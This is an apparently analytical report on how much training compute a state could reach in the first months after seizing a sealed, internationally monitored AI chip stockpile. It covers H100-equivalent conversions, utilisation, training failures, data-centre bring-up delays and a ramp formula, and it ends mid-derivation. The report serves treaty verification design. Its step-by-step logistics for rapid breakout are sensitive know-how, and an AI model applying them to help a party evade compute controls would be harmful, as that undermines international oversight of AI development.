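# Training compute reached in the first months after breaking out of a sealed AI chip stockpile

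## Sealed chip stockpiles and what breaking out means

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Some proposals for slowing or halting AI development rely on controlling these chips. An agreement to do so would probably leave its members with more chips than they had permitted uses for. The surplus could be switched off and locked away under international monitoring, but the chips would still work, and a government that changed its mind could take them back. The danger would depend largely on how many chips there are, how fast they run, how long it takes to get them running, and how much computation a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) requires.

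### Why an agreement would count chips

AI improves through more computation and better algorithms, but inspectors can physically check only the computation. A frontier training run needs thousands of costly, specialised chips that take up floor space and draw power, whereas an algorithm fits in a paper or a researcher's memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the verification of its draft treaty on this difference.

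The supply chain also helps. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, a single company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm makes the most complex machines used to etch the chips. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to count because someone has to find them first. Scher and colleagues would look for them using a combination of sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

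Counting chips doesn't stop a party from discovering a better training method and getting more out of the hardware it already has, so the same draft would also restrict some AI research.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third to the result takes 2 FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, whereas FLOP counts the total. 1e15 is shorthand for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

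Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2e15 FLOP/s, with 8-bit numbers. As a rough rule, doubling the precision halves the speed, giving about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The calculations here use the 16-bit rate and assume 40% utilisation, meaning that useful training averages 40% of the chip's peak rate over calendar time. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so each chip performs close to 1e21 FLOP of useful training per month.

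The computing power of a sealed stockpile depends on the chip models as well as the number of chips, because chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The A100 is older and slower, so the roughly 148,000 that Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2022 equal only about 47,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count.

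The measure is based on specifications on paper and ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A state would presumably want sealed chips for training.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Scher and colleagues give about 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025. At 1e21 FLOP per chip per month, that would take 4,000 H100s one month, or 400 H100s ten months. A limit on chips therefore also limits training. Their draft bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP, and under it nobody could keep more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. At the rate assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 1e24 FLOP.

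### What can happen to surplus chips

The number of chips an agreement makes surplus depends on what it still allows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference (running finished models for users). An agreement that stopped only research and training would have made surplus roughly 0.9 million of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. This is only an illustration, because the same chips can do either kind of work, and growing demand from users might absorb many of them if the agreement permitted it.

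The parties could destroy the surplus, which is the most secure choice because a state that wanted to resume training would first have to make or buy new chips. It is also expensive and irreversible. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a million would cost around $31 billion at that price. Owners would want compensation, and governments that expected the agreement to end once researchers had solved the safety problems behind it would be scrapping equipment they hoped to use again.

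Under monitored use, at the other end of the range, the chips stay in their data centres and keep doing permitted work, such as running existing models, while inspectors check that nobody trains a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that fewer inspections were needed later. Society keeps the benefit of the hardware, but inspectors must tell one kind of computation from another, and a party that expelled them would have a working cluster already installed, powered and connected.

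Sealed storage falls between the two. Under the agreement, AI chips stay switched off, sealed and monitored. Inspection is comparatively simple, because inspectors need to check only that all the chips are present and none is running. The owners keep their property and can reverse the decision, which might make it easier for a government to sign but also creates the risk that the chips will be put back to use. The owners do lose something by storing chips, because in the ordinary market newer chips overtake them. Epoch AI found that a leading chip trains its last frontier model a median of 3.9 years after its release. But an old chip still does as much arithmetic per second as when it was new, and if the agreement also held back the production of new chips, nothing would overtake it.

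### Breakout, diversion and withdrawal

Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, is the moment a party takes control of sealed chips to use them for prohibited training. That moment is month zero in every calculation here, regardless of what the party did beforehand or when the first chip starts running.

Covert diversion is a different problem from breaking out. A state might replace a few thousand sealed chips with dummies, or under-report a delivery, while continuing to admit inspectors. The need to avoid detection tends to keep diversion small or slow, but small quantities can add up where nobody counts chips on site. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That happened in a commercial market with many buyers and middlemen, and a guarded store with a full inventory should lose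 far fewer chips. Still, the upper end of the estimate is larger than the whole stockpile in this report's reference case, so diversion should have its own safeguards.

A party that breaks out gives up on lasting concealment. It shuts out the inspectors, cuts the seals and moves or powers up the chips in bulk. Other governments may know within hours or take weeks to be sure, but from month zero the party is racing against their response, so it has a strong incentive to use as many chips as it can as fast as it can.

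Unlike a breakout, a lawful withdrawal gives the other members warning before the store is opened. Treaties commonly let a member leave after a period of notice, and the others can use that period to negotiate, prepare sanctions or ready their own chips while the seals are still in place. The notice does not change how much training the departing state could do afterwards with a given number of chips. A state that gives notice but opens the store before the period runs out has broken out, and month zero is the day it opens the store.

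Real cases could be harder to classify than these definitions suggest. A government might spend a year wiring data halls and testing training software on permitted machines without touching a sealed chip. None of that is diversion, and some of it may be legal, but it would shorten the delay after a breakout.

### How much there would be to seal

About 20 million H100e had reached the market by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the total at more than 15 million. Not all of these chips were running, since installation takes weeks or months. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of the year if the typical lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The 20 million figure is the relevant one for an agreement, because uninstalled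 chips can be put into storage as easily as installed ones.

These are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for most of its individual figures, and the top of each interval is typically about twice the bottom. The count omits smaller manufacturers and includes retired chips, though retirements probably matter little because most of the stock is new.

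The stock is also growing fast, and tripled in 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million were added that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026, or around 33 million, would bring the total to somewhat above 50 million by the end of the year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, which gives nearly the same total. This projection is crude, but recent shipments suggest the order of magnitude is right. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs shipped by the chip firm Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At this rate, each year that passes before an agreement more than doubles the stock it would have to cover.

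Most of the stock belongs to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about 5 million H100e and Meta 2.3 million. This should make the chips easier to find, since an agreement could reach most of them through five sets of corporate records. The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models on them, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud providers, and Google and Meta use much of what they own for advertising, search and outside customers. Epoch AI estimates the computing that the five largest frontier developers were using, owned or rented, as follows:

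| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is just under 40% of the world's operating capacity if installation takes one quarter, and about 50% if it takes two quarters.

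For a breakout, the chips' location matters more than their ownership, because a government can seize only what it can physically reach. Customs and production data suggest that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. At those shares, about 14 million H100e of the stock at the end of 2025 would be in the United States and 2 million in China. If each country stored its surplus at home, the United States would have by far the largest stockpile, and the two countries would have very different incentives to break out.

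The reference case assumes a stockpile of 1 million usable H100e. That is a twentieth of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, perhaps a fiftieth of the total a year later, and about the size of the fleet that Meta Superintelligence Labs was using. It would be a modest part of the American stock, but half of the Chinese stock at the end of 2025. A state seizes the chips at month zero, gets no useful training out of them for one month, and then brings them into service at a steady pace over the next two. From the end of the third month, the whole stockpile runs at about 1e27 FLOP a month, enough to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 roughly every three hours. However, DeepSeek-R1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and other governments would be unlikely to wait three months before responding. The question is how many FLOP the state has accumulated by the end of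 each month, and whether that is enough to train a model that matters before anyone can stop it.

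## Converting a number of chips into training FLOP per month

Once a stockpile is running at full rate, its monthly output is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP per month = usable chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds in the month

In the reference case, one H100 performs 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 2.592e6, or about 1.03e21, FLOP per month. Rounding this to 1e21 introduces an error of about 3%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

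The table below compares these outputs with the pretraining of Beam, a coding and reasoning model from the company Reflection (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. This takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads, roughly 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out the correction. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters on each token and read 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP.

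| Usable H100e | FLOP per day | FLOP per month | Time to repeat Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3e23 | 1e25 | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 3.3e24 | 1e26 | 1 day |
| 1 million | 3.3e25 | 1e27 | 2.4 hours |
| 10 million | 3.3e26 | 1e28 | 15 minutes |

The last row corresponds to about half of all the computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The table is based on two unreliable assumptions: that a chip's peak rate has one agreed value, and that 40% of that rate is achievable at any scale.

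### Peak rates and number formats

Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers (BF16), but they can use the faster 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (FP4) formats if the model still trains well despite the extra rounding error. The H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, and it does not support 4-bit arithmetic.

It is easy to take the wrong figure from a specification sheet. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, twice the rates above. These are speeds "with sparsity", a feature that skips some of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Ordinary training is dense, meaning it has no such zeros to skip, so the lower rates apply.

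Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate for its H100e conversion because it believes the major labs now widely train at 8 bits. For most chips, a 16-bit conversion would give the same answer because they, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits. Google's Ironwood (the TPUv7), for example, goes from 2,307 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits to 4,614 at 8. But *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 459 teraFLOP/s in both formats for the TPU v5p, Ironwood's predecessor for training. An 8-bit conversion therefore counts a v5p as half as many H100s as a 16-bit conversion would. It counts Nvidia's new Rubin chip as more. Nvidia lists 4,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 for 4-bit training, so one Rubin is worth 4 H100s at 16 bits and nearly 9 at 8 bits.

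Suppose a country seals 650,000 chips of four kinds, including Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation between the H100 and Rubin. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100e. The 16-bit column below assumes the GB200 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. The last column uses 4-bit arithmetic on the chips that support it and compares every chip's speed with an H100's at 8 bits.

| Chip | Number stored | H100s' worth at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits where possible |
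|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| TPU v5p | 250,000 | 116,000 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| GB200 | 100,000 | 253,000 | 253,000 | 505,000 |
| Rubin | 50,000 | 202,000 | 442,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | 650,000 | 821,000 | 1,003,000 | 1,697,000 |

This store holds almost exactly 1 million H100e by Epoch AI's method. A party training at 16 bits would get 18% less compute than this, while one that had mastered 4-bit training could get up to 70% more. The 50,000 Rubins, a thirteenth of the chips, account for most of the difference. An inventory that gave only a total in H100e would hide this, so an agreement should record the chip models and keep the conversion separate. It should also specify whether "8-bit" means floating point or integer, because NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB300s (a later version of the GB200) at 720 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit floating point but only 24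 petaOPS for 8-bit integers.

A party can use a good part of the extra speed of 8-bit arithmetic in training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports training a model for mathematics and search with matrix multiplications at 8 bits and everything else at 16 or 32. Training sustained about 585 teraFLOP/s per H100, and the paper attributes a 1.5-fold speed-up to the 8-bit methods, less than the theoretical twofold gain. The reference case assumes an average of about 400 teraFLOP/s over calendar time.

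The case for 4-bit training is weaker. Most training probably did not use it in late 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank study of export controls. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares two training runs of the same model on 64 chips, one at 16 bits and one with much of the arithmetic at 4 bits. The 4-bit run was stable, but its prediction error on unseen text ended at 2.39, against 2.30 for the 16-bit run, so making up the lost quality would use some of the added speed. Reflection still trained Beam mainly at 16 bits in 2026. The 16-bit rate in the reference case is a sensible middle assumption, though probably somewhat low for a party experienced in 8-bit training.

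### What goes into utilisation

Utilisation over calendar time is itself a product:

utilisation = arithmetic efficiency while running × share of time spent on lasting progress × share of chips in the run

The first factor, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the arithmetic that the model strictly needs divided by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Chips fall short of peak when they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and when they run operations that don't suit their fast circuits. The second factor, often called goodput, is the share of time left after subtracting failures, restarts and discarded work. The third accounts for working chips that the operators hold back as spares. An MFU of 45%, goodput of 93% and 5% spares would give the reference case's 40%.

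An MFU figure is useful only if the reader knows which peak throughput it was calculated from. *ZGCM-1* reports 585 teraFLOP/s per H100, which is 60% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 30% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 60% by the 8-bit peak would give twice the true output.

Beam is a useful case because Reflection published all three factors. It pretrained the model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% of the 16-bit peak once the run had settled but averaged 18%, because the system took time to regain speed after each restart. Goodput was 77%, so the chips in the run averaged about 14% of peak over calendar time. The 3.3e24 FLOP computed earlier implies nearly the same utilisation, since it is 13% of what 6,144 of these chips could have done at peak in 21.9 days. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as warm spares for low-priority work. Counting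 the spares, utilisation was about 12%.

That is less than a third of the 40% in the reference case. Beam's design is probably part of the reason. It uses fewer than 5% of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so the chips do little arithmetic relative to the data they move. Software tuning also matters, and replacing a single routine that had been crowding out communication between chips shortened each training step by 10%. In later training stages, MFU was 13.7% on long documents and 7.7% on very long ones. A state that copied this kind of design would accumulate FLOP slowly, but developers choose sparse models because they expect to need fewer FLOP for the same capability.

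### Failures, restarts and spares

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in sync. Each group of chips processes its share of the data, the groups combine their corrections, and every chip updates its copy of the model before the next step begins. If one chip fails, the rest stop, and the run restarts from its last saved state.

Meta's Llama 3 training run in 2024 had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Operators have since become good at recovering from failures at this scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training across several 8,960-chip groups of TPU v5ps in different data centres, with those chips computing 93.4% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues report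 an equivalent figure of 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

Meta's later experience suggests that failures begin to take up much more of the training time somewhere between 32,000 and 100,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 95–97% productive time for a run on about 32,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and a full restart took up to 10, leaving 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the chips into groups that each held a complete copy of the model, so that when a chip failed, only its group dropped out. This cut the stall after each failure to about 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

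| Run | Chips | Duration | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 3 months | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | – | 93% |
| Meta | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% |
| Meta, all chips in step | about 100,000 | – | 44% |
| Meta, separate groups | about 100,000 | – | 80% |
| Beam, whole run | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 77% |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 6,144 | 3.4 days | 92% |

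Beam had the fewest chips in the table, but its goodput over the whole run was lower than that of any other run except Meta's with all chips in step. Some of the loss came from the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, but most came from 103 recoveries. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes but took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Goodput rose from 73% to 92% after Reflection relaunched the run with fixes that included better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. A state running a newly assembled cluster would probably start nearer 73% and improve as its engineers found the faults.

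Some faults also take longer to resolve than a restart. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from chips that produced wrong numbers, sometimes without reporting any error. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

Spares reduce the time lost but leave fewer chips for the run. Reflection keeps 8 of the 72 chips in each rack as spares, which is a ninth. Google can end up with the same share, since an Ironwood system has 144 blocks of 64 chips and four typical large jobs occupy 128 blocks, leaving a ninth as substitutes. In the reference case, the 40% already accounts for spares, so they should not also be subtracted from the million usable chips, which exclude any that fail to restart after storage.

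### Whether the whole stockpile can serve one run

In the formula, a million chips are ten times as useful as 100,000, which would be wrong for a single run with today's published methods. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a million would suffer one about every 110 seconds. A 10-minute restart would never finish before the next failure, and even the 3-minute stall that Salpekar and colleagues achieved would be too long. Failures may also rise faster than the number of chips. Meta's failure rate on 32,000 chips implies one failure about every 50 minutes on 100,000, assuming eight chips to a server, but the company actually saw one every 18 minutes.

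Better fault tolerance should help, though the evidence at this scale comes from simulation. *SPARe* (2026) models a cluster of 600,000 H100s and finds that spreading redundant work among groups of chips improves training time by 40–50% over simpler methods. In practice, a party would have to let groups of chips run more independently and combine their results less often.

A million H100e would also be hard to put in one place. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the reference stockpile would fill about two such campuses. Splitting a run across buildings is already normal. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model within one building and sends only the combined corrections between buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously across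 data centres, which shows that this is possible at least on Google's network. A state with several sites would need links of similar quality between them.

Mixing chips makes coordination harder. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. In the 650,000-chip store above, every chip would run at the speed of a TPU v5p, and 16-bit output would fall from the equivalent of 821,000 H100s to about 300,000. Sensible engineers would give faster chips more work or group similar chips together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports a test with eight groups of chips from two TPU generations. Goodput was 84% when each group had to wait for all the others, and 100% when the system could proceed with the results of a single group. The model was just as good, but it had only 2 billion parameters, and all the chips were Google's.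 Combining TPUs with Nvidia chips would also mean making two sets of software work together, so it might be easier to give the two kinds of chip separate jobs.

Batch size, the amount of text that the chips process between updates, sets another limit. Beyond some point, a larger batch yields mostly the same corrections as a smaller one, so the extra chips save little time. Meta's steps took about 20 seconds, in which a million H100s at the reference rate perform 8e21 FLOP. Even for a model using 900 billion parameters per token, the top of the range Meta had in mind, each batch would contain nearly 1.5 billion tokens. The chips would use up Beam's entire pretraining data in under four days. Steps of 2 seconds would reduce the batch to 150 million tokens, but the sites would have to exchange their corrections ten times as often. The useful maximum differs between models and tends to rise as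 training proceeds, so this arithmetic doesn't give a firm ceiling, but it does suggest that a million chips would suit a very large model better than a small one.

Chips that don't fit into the main run could still be used for reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. For Beam, this stage used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with roughly four to five chips generating attempts for each one that updated the model. The generating chips need fresh copies of the model from time to time but don't have to stay synchronized, which would suit a scattered and mixed stockpile. However, they do less arithmetic relative to their rated speed, because memory usually limits them. The reference case's 1e27 FLOP a month is therefore more plausible as the output of a whole training programme than of one pretraining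 run.

### The reference case at 20% and 50% utilisation

Output is proportional to utilisation, so the reference case is easy to recompute for other utilisation rates. The last column below subtracts two months of full output to account for the month of dead time and the two-month ramp.

| Utilisation | FLOP per chip per month | 1 million H100e, per month at full rate | Total by end of month six |
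|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5e20 | 5e26 | 2e27 |
| 40% (reference) | 1e21 | 1e27 | 4e27 |
| 50% | 1.25e21 | 1.25e27 | 5e27 |

Combining published figures gives values close to both alternatives. Beam's settled MFU of 21%, multiplied by the 92% goodput it reached after the fixes, gives 19%. For the higher alternative, *ZGCM-1*'s 60% MFU, multiplied by Gemini 2.5's 93% goodput and reduced by a ninth for chips held as spares, gives 50% of the 16-bit peak. No single run achieved that combination, and the Gemini figure comes from different chips and a much larger system, so 50% is an optimistic case for a party that trains well at 8 bits.

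Low utilization could reduce output by more than high utilization could raise it. Going from 40% to 50% would increase output by a quarter, while falling to 20% would halve it, the same as losing 500,000 of the million chips. Even 20% may be too high for the first months. At the 14% that Reflection averaged over Beam's pretraining, a million H100e would produce about 3.5e26 FLOP a month. At that rate, the state would need almost three months to match one month of the reference case.

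## Delays before the chips run at full rate

A seized chip can't train anything until it has power, cooling, a network and working software. The reference case allows one month for the first chips to be ready and two more months for the rest. How realistic this is depends mainly on where the sealed chips were kept.

### From cutting the seals to a stable run

Engineers call the work of getting chips running in a data centre "bring-up". CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) divides it into five phases: power, cooling, networking, servers and software. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has been through these phases in about 50 data centres. A state breaking out would also have to collect the chips beforehand and deal with the faulty ones afterwards.

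Collecting the chips is probably the easiest step. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024) describes racks that each hold 64 H100s in eight servers. At that density, a million H100s would fill 125,000 servers in about 15,600 racks. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the AI company Imbue's account of setting up 4,088 H100s, mentions servers weighing 200 pounds each. Without racks and packaging, 125,000 such servers would weigh about 11,000 tonnes, or nearly 600 lorry loads of 20 tonnes. A government could move that in a few weeks at most.

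Power is harder to supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the power needs of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis, at about 300 MW. At the same ratio, a million H100s would need roughly 1.5 GW. Newer chips use less power for the same arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, GB200s equivalent to a million H100s would draw about 0.8 GW, and cooling and other overheads typically add another 30%. A government could take that much electricity from other users, but it would still need transformers and cables to deliver it to the buildings that house the chips. The owners of Colossus used portable gas generators to cover part of their shortfall in grid power.

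Cooling has to work before the chips can run for long, and problems with it often appear only when engineers switch the equipment on. At Imbue, network switches overheated before carrying any data, because gaps between them let hot air flow back to the front. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months, even though the cloud companies already had the servers.

The next delay is installing the racks and cabling. Imbue's cluster had more than 12,000 connections, and a single unreliable one could slow a whole training run. The first wiring plan mistakenly produced eight separate networks instead of one, so the top level needed rewiring. With the same number of connections per chip, a million chips would have about 3 million connections.

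Testing then reveals the broken parts. About 10% of Imbue's new machines failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as loose cables and dead power supplies. Technicians had to take out and refit internal cables in around a quarter of all the machines. At the same rates, 12,500 of 125,000 servers would fail to start and about 31,000 would need cables refitted. If two technicians needed an hour for each of the 31,000, about 800 people could finish the job in two weeks, so labour alone needn't cause a long delay. Operators would already have found many of these early faults in chips that had run for a year before sealing, though moving and storing the chips could cause others.

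Software set-up takes little time if a state has prepared for it. Akesson and Panchasara (2026), in *From the rack to ready*, describe how the cloud company Crusoe set up 741 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. Its system succeeded on 730 at the first pass, and the other 11 had hardware faults. A server that needed every firmware update took about 78 minutes, and one with current firmware took under 20. Stored servers would probably need the full 78 minutes. A state setting up 1,000 at a time could then finish 125,000 in about a week. These figures are a vendor's account of its own product. Crusoe's previous tool succeeded in only about 30% of attempts, so an unprepared state could do far worse.

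The last step is to keep a training run going. Imbue's slowest check, for stalls in communication between machines, took 12 to 24 hours. After that, Imbue expected about 3% of machines to break each week, mostly the same few repeatedly, so its engineers built up a set of machines they knew to be reliable. Frequent restarts, like those early in Beam's pretraining, would add to the delay. If each chip ran at 20% utilisation instead of 40% for its first month, the state would lose as much compute as from an extra half-month of dead time.

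### Which steps can overlap

A state could have halls, power, cooling and cables ready before month zero. From then on, different parts of the stockpile could be at different stages of installation. Colossus is made up of groups of 512 chips, and one team of engineers could test a group while another cabled the next.

Imbue used healthy machines while others awaited repair, and ran training jobs on 100 to 200 of its 511 machines while it was still fixing the network. But some steps have to wait for others. Operators can't test a rack under load until it has power and cooling, or test the whole network until most of it is in place.

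Because of this overlap, the first useful group of chips determines the dead time, and the remaining groups determine the ramp. Good preparation can shorten both, but a shortage of network parts might affect only the ramp, since the available parts could go to the first groups.

### Chips sealed in a data centre and chips in a warehouse

Breakout would be quickest from a working data centre where the chips had stayed in their racks with the cables attached. The state would still need to restart the cooling, update the firmware and replace failed parts, but most of the wiring would have worked before. A few weeks of dead time and a ramp of about a month seem plausible. The main uncertainty is power, because a utility might have given an idle site's supply to someone else.

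Stockpiled chips need data center space before they can run. Developers call a building a powered shell when its exterior and electricity supply are finished but its interior is still empty. In Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says there is plenty of power for the next couple of years and the real difficulty is finding powered shells. Fortune (2025) reports that CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast by $100–200 million because one developer was behind schedule. A state that stockpiled chips without building data halls would have the same problem on a larger scale.

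Moving chips into a warehouse leaves empty data center halls behind. If the owners kept those halls intact, they could reinstall the chips there, and storage might delay full-rate operation by only a few weeks. If they had filled the halls with other equipment or dismantled the power supply, the delay could be many months. Inspectors therefore need to watch the halls as well as the warehouse to estimate how fast a state could break out.

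The delay also depends on how the owners packed the chips. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* explains that the designers of Colossus treated the rack as the standard unit and the building as little more than a container. A state that had stored complete racks could roll them into any hall with suitable power and cooling, but if it had stored loose servers, it would have to rebuild the racks first.

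### How long comparable projects have taken

No one has restarted a large sealed stockpile, so the best evidence comes from new data centres. Colossus is the best-known fast build. NVIDIA (2024) says that it and xAI (now SpaceXAI) built the facility and installed its first 100,000 chips in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI saved time by taking over a disused industrial building. The 19 days are the closest published match to the time needed to move stored racks into a finished hall and start training, but NVIDIA does not say how many of the 100,000 chips were used when training began.

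Companies' own timelines tend to make their projects look faster than they were. Data Center Frontier reports that doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips took about 92 days, but according to Epoch AI, the first 100,000 were running in September 2024 and the second 100,000 were online by February 2025, about five months later.

Larger sites take longer to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses two Epoch AI figures to work out how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about 4 months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is expected to take 12 months. The first figure matches the 122 days for Colossus. The second appears to be xAI's own projection for its next site, Colossus 2, and is at the fast end of the 1 to 3.6 year range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

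Colossus 2 seems to have missed that target, despite a quick start. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it reached 200 MW in six months, when comparable clusters had taken around 15. SemiAnalysis thought it could reach a gigawatt three months later, and Epoch AI expected it to do so in February 2026. But according to Epoch AI's satellite-based model, only the first 110,000 chips were running there in January, enough to draw about 230 MW. At the end of March, SpaceX reported 1 GW of total computing capacity, nearly all of it at the two Colossus sites.

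| Period measured | Time taken | Closest case for stored chips |
|---|---|---|
| First rack to start of training, Colossus | 19 days | Complete racks going into a finished hall |
| Fit-out of a powered shell, CoreWeave average | 1–2 months | Warehouse, with shells ready |
| Finished roof to first operation, Epoch AI's default | 150 days | Warehouse, with bare buildings |
| Whole facility and 100,000 chips, Colossus | 122 days | Warehouse, with an old industrial building to convert |
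| Start of construction to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years | Warehouse, with no buildings |

Epoch AI assumes the 150 days when satellite images show a finished roof but no direct sign of operation. This period covers work on the interior, racks and network, and Epoch AI allows longer if power or cooling is missing. CoreWeave's one to two months is shorter partly because it starts only once the building has power.

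A state could beat some of these times because it would already have the chips and could override planning rules or take over buildings. But a state under sanctions might lose the kind of help the companies had. NVIDIA worked on Colossus, and Dell helped Imbue repair its servers and update their firmware.

Scale is a bigger difficulty, because the reference ramp brings 500,000 H100e into service each month. Even if all 100,000 chips at Colossus had been running after 19 days, the rate would have been only about 160,000 a month, so a state would need at least three equally fast teams, each with its own halls. CoreWeave expects to add at least 0.7 GW over the last nine months of 2026, or about 80 MW a month, whereas bringing a million H100s online over two months would add about 750 MW a month. CoreWeave could presumably go faster if it had every chip and building from the start. The industry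 as a whole has exceeded the reference rate, since chipmakers sold about 1.1 million H100e a month in 2025 and customers typically had them running within a few months. A two-month ramp from a warehouse is therefore possible, but it would take something like a national mobilisation and halls that were already waiting. For chips sealed in place, two months is a fairly cautious assumption.

### Training compute month by month

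Let R be the stockpile's monthly output at full rate. Let d be the dead time, r the length of the ramp, and t the time since breakout, all in months. The total training compute is zero until t reaches d.

During the ramp, the share of chips at work rises steadily and equals (t − d)/r, so monthly output is R(t − d)/r. The total so far is the area under a rising straight line, a triangle with base t − d and height R(t − d)/r:

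total during the ramp = R(t − d)² / (2r)

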